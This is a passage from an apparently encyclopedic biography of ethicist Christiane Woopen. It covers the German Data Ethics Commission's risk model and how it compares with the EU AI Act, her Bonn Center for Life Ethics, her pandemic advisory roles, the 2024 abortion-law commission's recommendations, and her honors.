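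The bank would be liable for the system's mistakes to at least the same extent as for an employee's. The commission rejected proposals to make advanced systems legal persons that would pay for damage themselves. Insofar as these proposals treated humans and machines as equivalent, it called them ethically indefensible. The EGE had reached much the same conclusion in its argument about autonomy. Woopen served on both bodies, which may help explain the similarity, but both also based their principles on European fundamental rights.

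The commission was especially cautious about the state's use of algorithmic systems. It wanted a comprehensive risk assessment whenever a public authority used one, and it would allow courts to use them only for peripheral tasks. But it also wanted more automation in routine administration, such as the payment of benefits.

### Objections

The most detailed criticism came from Bitkom (2020), Germany's digital industry association. It welcomed the rejection of data ownership and the call for better-equipped data protection authorities, but thought the commission treated algorithms as dangerous in themselves. It asked whether, if a drinks machine was the standard for harmlessness, everything more dangerous would need supervision. It thought regulating ordinary price-setting because of hidden discrimination was excessive, and warned that risk assessments would cost small companies proportionally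 more than large ones.

Wendehorst (2021) stated in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* that most algorithmic systems needed no regulation. The commission intended this, but its published examples gave companies little help in telling whether their systems belonged to that majority, even in common cases such as a shop with simple automatic pricing.

The commission's definition of criticality expressly includes both the possible damage and its probability, so Bitkom was wrong when it also complained that the commission seemed to consider only the damage. Its complaint about the boundaries between the levels was justified, because "regular or significant" harm is hard to tell apart from "serious" harm. The difference could decide whether a company had to reveal how its system worked. The commission had left lawmakers to develop the detailed criteria, so its model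 was not ready for use.

Bitkom wanted regulators to compare each system with what would happen without it. A human loan officer can be prejudiced too, and an algorithm may reveal the prejudice. The commission defined criticality only by the harm a system could do, without counting the harm it prevents. A regulator who followed this definition strictly could therefore hinder a system that was fairer than the people it replaced. Customers would still need a way to challenge its errors.

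Consumer and data protection advocates mostly supported the Opinion. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) used it as the basis for demands on EU lawmakers in *Recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission* (2019), and its *Evaluierung* (2021) examined what Berlin and Brussels had done. Kelber praised the commission's findings in his office's press release, *Report of the Data Ethics Commission strengthens Data Protection* (2019). Both had reason to favour the Opinion, because Kelber and the head of vzbv had helped to write it.

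Before the Opinion appeared, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that studies automated decisions, had pointed out that Germany had several expert bodies working on the subject, but that it was sometimes unclear how their results would feed into government policy. In January 2024, Wendehorst found in *Datenethikkommission revisited* that lawmakers had addressed the overwhelming majority of the Opinion's recommendations in some form, largely through EU law. She saw progress at the national level almost only where interest groups had pressed hard for it.

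### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The commission had called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted systems into four classes of risk. The act would ban systems with unacceptable risk, set requirements that high-risk systems must meet before they go on the market, require transparency for limited-risk systems, and add no new duties for minimal-risk ones.

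The EU proposal looked much like the German pyramid with one level fewer, but it classified systems differently. The Data Ethics Commission wanted a single set of criteria for judging any system. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel's *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* describes the EU proposal as defining high risk mainly through product safety law and a list of areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services. In this respect the proposal was closer to the position of Bitkom, which had insisted on assessing risks sector by sector. A list makes it easier for a company to tell whether its system is high-risk, but it can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to include.

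Wendehorst warned in 2021 that the two pyramids differed in important ways despite their similar colors. Most providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance, whereas the Germans had considered official approval from level 3. The proposal would also have given the bank's customer no right to an explanation or to fair treatment. The proposed ban on social scoring, the rating of people's general behavior, covered only public authorities, and she asked whether it should not also apply to powerful online platforms.

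The final Act of 2024 narrowed some of these gaps. It extended the ban on social scoring to private operators and gave people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. It also added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the German pyramid had not treated as a separate category. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as credit checks and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

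There is fairly good evidence that the German Opinion influenced the Act. The European Commission's white paper on AI of February 2020 mentioned the proposal for five levels, so the drafters knew of it, and one of the European Commission's advisers had sat on the German body. Wendehorst stated that EU lawmakers had followed the German commission's concepts on criticality and rights in jointly created data, though she was judging her own work. Heesen and colleagues agreed that the EU proposal rests on the idea of criticality, but they found the same idea in several existing models. The Opinion was therefore probably one of several influences on the Act's graded structure.

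By 2024 Wendehorst considered almost all the recommendations either settled or in need of substantial rewording. She did not think the same group should simply update them. She thought a new commission would need a largely new mandate and more social scientists, and could concentrate on a few subjects, such as how digital technology affects democracy and social cohesion.

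## The Bonn center, later advisory posts and honors

Woopen left ceres in September 2021 and became the University of Bonn's first Hertz professor the next month. The university created these chairs, named after the physicist Heinrich Hertz, for its six transdisciplinary research areas, in which scholars from different faculties work together on large social problems. It expects the holders to open new fields of research and link disciplines, according to its *Center for Life Ethics to Open* (2022). Woopen's field is "life ethics". According to the university's page about the chair, she says she owes the appointment to her new center, which allows her to pursue a "new ethical approach".

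### The Center for Life Ethics

The Center for Life Ethics opened officially on 24 October 2022. For the ceremony, Woopen planned a debate on how people look at life, with professors from all seven faculties, a student and a younger researcher. ceres had already brought several faculties together, but it dealt with health, while the Bonn center deals with life in general, including life that isn't human.

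Its researchers study four forces that they think are changing how people live: technologization, economization, ecologization and globalization. Roughly, these are the growing influence of technology, markets, environmental concerns and worldwide connections. The center has a senior researcher for each, and a fifth for "transformation and governance", according to the Center for Life Ethics' *Team*. In 2019, before the move, Woopen and three colleagues wrote about economization in a German medical journal, describing pediatrics as caught between ethics and economics.

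The Center for Life Ethics defines the ethical good as respecting or promoting "the development, beauty, and abundance of all life". A newer version of the definition, on the page for the center's *House for Young Thinking*, adds the "embeddedness" of life, presumably because living things depend on one another.

This starting point is much broader than human dignity and human rights, on which Woopen's advisory bodies in Brussels and Berlin had based their principles. It gives people a reason to protect a forest that nobody uses, but it is less helpful when living things compete. A dam can replace a coal plant but also wipe out the fish in a river, so someone who cares about all life has reasons to build it and reasons not to. Respecting life and promoting it can also require different actions, such as leaving a wetland alone or restocking it. The center would need further principles to decide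 such cases.

The center's "Haus für junges Denken" (literally "house for young thinking") is a meeting place for researchers and the public. The university's press office translated the name as "House for Young Thinkers", but the events are open to people of any age. Woopen said in 2022 that she wanted to work there with different groups in society on possible solutions to urgent problems.

The center's regular course is the "ThinkJourney", in which invited experts discuss the kind of future people want. It began in the winter of 2022/23 as a lecture series with an excursion. In 2023 the question in its title changed from how we *should* live in the future to how we *want* to live. In the summer of 2025 the course met for 90 minutes a week and was open to students, scientists and anyone else interested. One session covered quantum computing and ethics, and another the following winter covered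 the future of energy supply. The center has also worked with artists. In September 2025 the fellows of a joint program for the arts and sciences presented their first works, on the theme of "tipping points".

### Ethics in the design of technology

The University of Bonn lists Woopen's three main research interests as the ethics of AI, neuroethics and the theory of ethics. Much of her work in Bonn concerns technology in medicine. Since October 2021 she has led the ethics part of ELSI-SAT, a joint project with Stuttgart Media University. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and social implications of research.

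Mehlich and Woopen (2025) argue in *From applied ethics to innovation practice* that developers often deal with these implications too late, which creates serious risks for regulators, users and society. Jan Mehlich is the center's senior researcher for ecologization. The two propose "ethics by design", in which developers consider ethical questions while they are still making the basic decisions about a product. They focus mainly on technology for health and nursing care.

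Suppose a company is designing a device to detect falls in a nursing home. If its engineers choose a camera and ask for ethical advice shortly before the launch, an adviser can do little more than suggest blurring the picture or restricting who sees it. Engineers who think about privacy at the start can still choose a pressure mat, which takes no pictures.

Mehlich and Woopen state that their approach can bring out, analyze and control the ethical implications of design choices early, and help people make decisions in line with ethical values. "Control" is a strong word. In 1980 the social scientist David Collingridge pointed out that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are hard to predict, but hard to change by the time people know them. Early discussion helps with the effects a team can foresee, but somebody still has to watch for others once the product is in use.

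The team also has to decide which values matter most. If the mat misses falls that a camera would detect, the residents gain privacy but lose safety. A good method makes the engineers notice this conflict but can't resolve it for them. If the manufacturer alone decides, it may prefer the cheaper device, so the residents and nursing staff should also have a say.

In 2022 Woopen and three colleagues, Berghold, Hübner and Schmitz-Luhn, published *Tech-Giganten im Gesundheitswesen*, a report on what large technology companies do in health care and its legal and ethical implications. The Data Ethics Commission had also been concerned about companies with great market power.

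### Advice during the pandemic

Woopen continued to advise governments and international bodies. In April 2020, while she was still in Cologne, Armin Laschet, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, appointed her to a council of twelve experts on the coronavirus. He wanted advice on the economic and social consequences of the pandemic as well as the medical ones. She served until 2021.

She also joined the oversight panel of the COVID-19 Scenarios Project, according to the International Science Council's *Christiane Woopen*. Scenarios describe several ways events could develop, without predicting which will happen, so that governments can check whether their plans would work in more than one. In February 2021 Woopen and six co-authors published "Future scenarios for the COVID-19 pandemic" in the medical journal *The Lancet*.

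From 2018 to 2021 she was also a member of the High-Tech Forum, which advised the German government on its innovation strategy. According to Hightech-Forum's *Professor Christiane Woopen*, she worked on public participation, social innovation, and the combination of biology with information technology, and the forum published discussion papers on the last two.

### The commission on abortion law

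Her most important advisory post after 2021 returned to the subject of her early research. The parties that formed the German government in 2021 had agreed to have experts examine whether the country could regulate abortion outside the criminal code. The ministers of health, justice and family affairs appointed the experts on 27 March 2023, according to the University of Konstanz's *Commission on reproductive self-determination and reproductive medicine*. Nine of the 18 experts, including Woopen, worked on abortion, and the other nine on egg donation and surrogacy.

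Woopen was still a member of the commission when it presented its results on 15 April 2024. In the short version of its report, the Kommission zur reproduktiven Selbstbestimmung und Fortpflanzungsmedizin lists her in the abortion group as the member responsible for ethics. The other eight members of the group each took charge of at least one chapter or part of a chapter, but Woopen had no chapter of her own because the group considered ethical questions wherever they came up. Her individual contribution is therefore hard to identify, but she supported all of the group's recommendations, which were adopted unanimously.

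The group's reasoning starts from two sets of constitutional rights. The state has to protect unborn life from implantation at the latest. But the unborn can exist only inside the woman's body, and the group thought this was a good reason to give its right to life less weight than a born person's. The group left open whether this weight stays the same until the fetus could survive outside the womb or increases gradually. In either case, the right to life is strong once the fetus could survive, and complete at birth. Woopen had argued for gradually increasing protection in the 2011 debate on PGD.

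The woman's rights, by contrast, weigh most at the beginning, when she has nearly the whole pregnancy ahead of her. The longer she has been pregnant, the more she can legally be expected to continue.

The group drew different conclusions for the three phases of a pregnancy:

| Phase | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| First weeks after implantation | Abortion with the woman's consent should be lawful and free of punishment |
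| From then until the fetus could survive outside the womb | Parliament may decide how long abortion remains lawful |
| After that point | Abortion should generally be unlawful |

Whenever abortion is otherwise unlawful, parliament would have to allow exceptions for women who cannot reasonably be expected to continue the pregnancy, especially because their life or health is in danger. Forcing a woman to have an abortion, or to forgo one, would remain a crime.

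For most women, the change in the first phase would matter mainly in principle, since early abortions after counseling already go unpunished. But public health insurance doesn't normally pay for them while they remain formally unlawful, and the group wanted insurance law to match the new classification.

The group did not insist on abolishing compulsory counseling and left the decision to parliament. One argument for keeping it was that every woman would receive information, and those under pressure or threatened with violence would have a chance to get help. The arguments against it were that counselors regard voluntary participation as a professional standard and that an appointment can delay the abortion. The group found no reliable evidence on whether compulsory counseling leads women to continue their pregnancies. It did want to end the rule that counselors should encourage women to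 have the child.

The group was least specific about women who, like those in Woopen's counseling study, receive a serious prenatal diagnosis late in pregnancy. The law treats such a diagnosis as part of the danger to the woman's health. The group called this unclear, because the danger often comes from the thought of caring for the child after birth rather than from the pregnancy itself. A doctor must then judge whether she could reasonably avoid the danger in another way, such as by giving the child up for adoption, but the law gives no criteria for this. Parliament could make the diagnosis a separate ground for abortion, as German law once did, but this might violate the constitutional ban on discrimination against disabled people. The group asked parliament to revise the rules but proposed no solution of its own. These cases are rare, since fewer than 1% of German abortions take place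 after the fetus could survive outside the womb.

The German Society for Gynecology and Obstetrics (DGGG) supported the medical recommendations for early and late pregnancy but objected to the idea that human dignity could depend on the stage of development. The objection is only partly fair to the group it was criticizing, which tied the strength of the right to life to the stage of development but left open whether the constitutional guarantee of dignity applies before birth. Still, the group said there were good reasons to think the guarantee begins only at birth. A doctor who treats premature babies may well find that hard to accept, because a fetus of 30 weeks is no less developed than a baby born at 30 weeks.

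The society also complained that many questions about the middle phase were still unanswered. The group had a good defense, because it had concluded that the constitution permits several answers. Picking one would have meant making a political choice that belongs to parliament.

The group openly disagreed on one point. Most members thought that women in some regions had difficulty finding a doctor, and relied on a study that found better provision in the north and east of Germany than in the south and west. Some members, whom the report does not name, considered the data too weak to show this. The Berlin gynecologist Matthias David (2025) went further in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme als geladener Sachverständiger*, telling the Bundestag that safe and accessible care was available throughout the country.

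He was giving evidence for the Bundestag legal committee's hearing on 10 February 2025 on a bill to reform the abortion law. Parliament did not vote on the bill before the election later that month. Lauer (2025), in *Die Arbeit der Kommission zur reproduktiven Selbstbestimmung und Fortpflanzungsmedizin*, reports that in a survey of 5,000 adults for the family ministry in spring 2024, 80% said it was wrong for the law to treat abortion as a crime. In 2025 the German Medical Assembly, the doctors' national parliament, also called for decriminalization but wanted to keep compulsory counseling. This was one of the options the commission had left open, although Lauer writes that the commission had demanded voluntary counseling.

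### Company boards and honors

In 2017 Woopen joined the scientific advisory board of Techniker Krankenkasse, a large public health insurer. Since 2018 she has served on Deutsche Telekom's Data Privacy Advisory Board and on the supervisory board of Agaplesion, a non-profit hospital group, according to the University of Bonn. The Agaplesion post carries more power, because a German supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's management, while an advisory board can only make recommendations.

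Woopen received Germany's Federal Cross of Merit 1st Class in 2018, although the International Science Council gives the year as 2017. In 2019 Academia Europaea elected her to its section on the human mind and its complexity. She is also a member of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities and of the North Rhine-Westphalian academy.

In 2022 she won the Wilhelm Weber Prize, which honors outstanding services to Christian social teaching, the churches' thinking on justice, work and the economy. Her ties to church organizations go back to her work for the Cusanuswerk in the early 1990s, and she has served on the council of the Catholic charity Caritas in Cologne since 2014. Despite these ties, she supported legalizing early abortion in 2024, against the teaching of the Catholic Church. In 2025 she received the Order of Merit of North Rhine-Westphalia and became an honorary member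 of Mexico's National Academy of Medicine.
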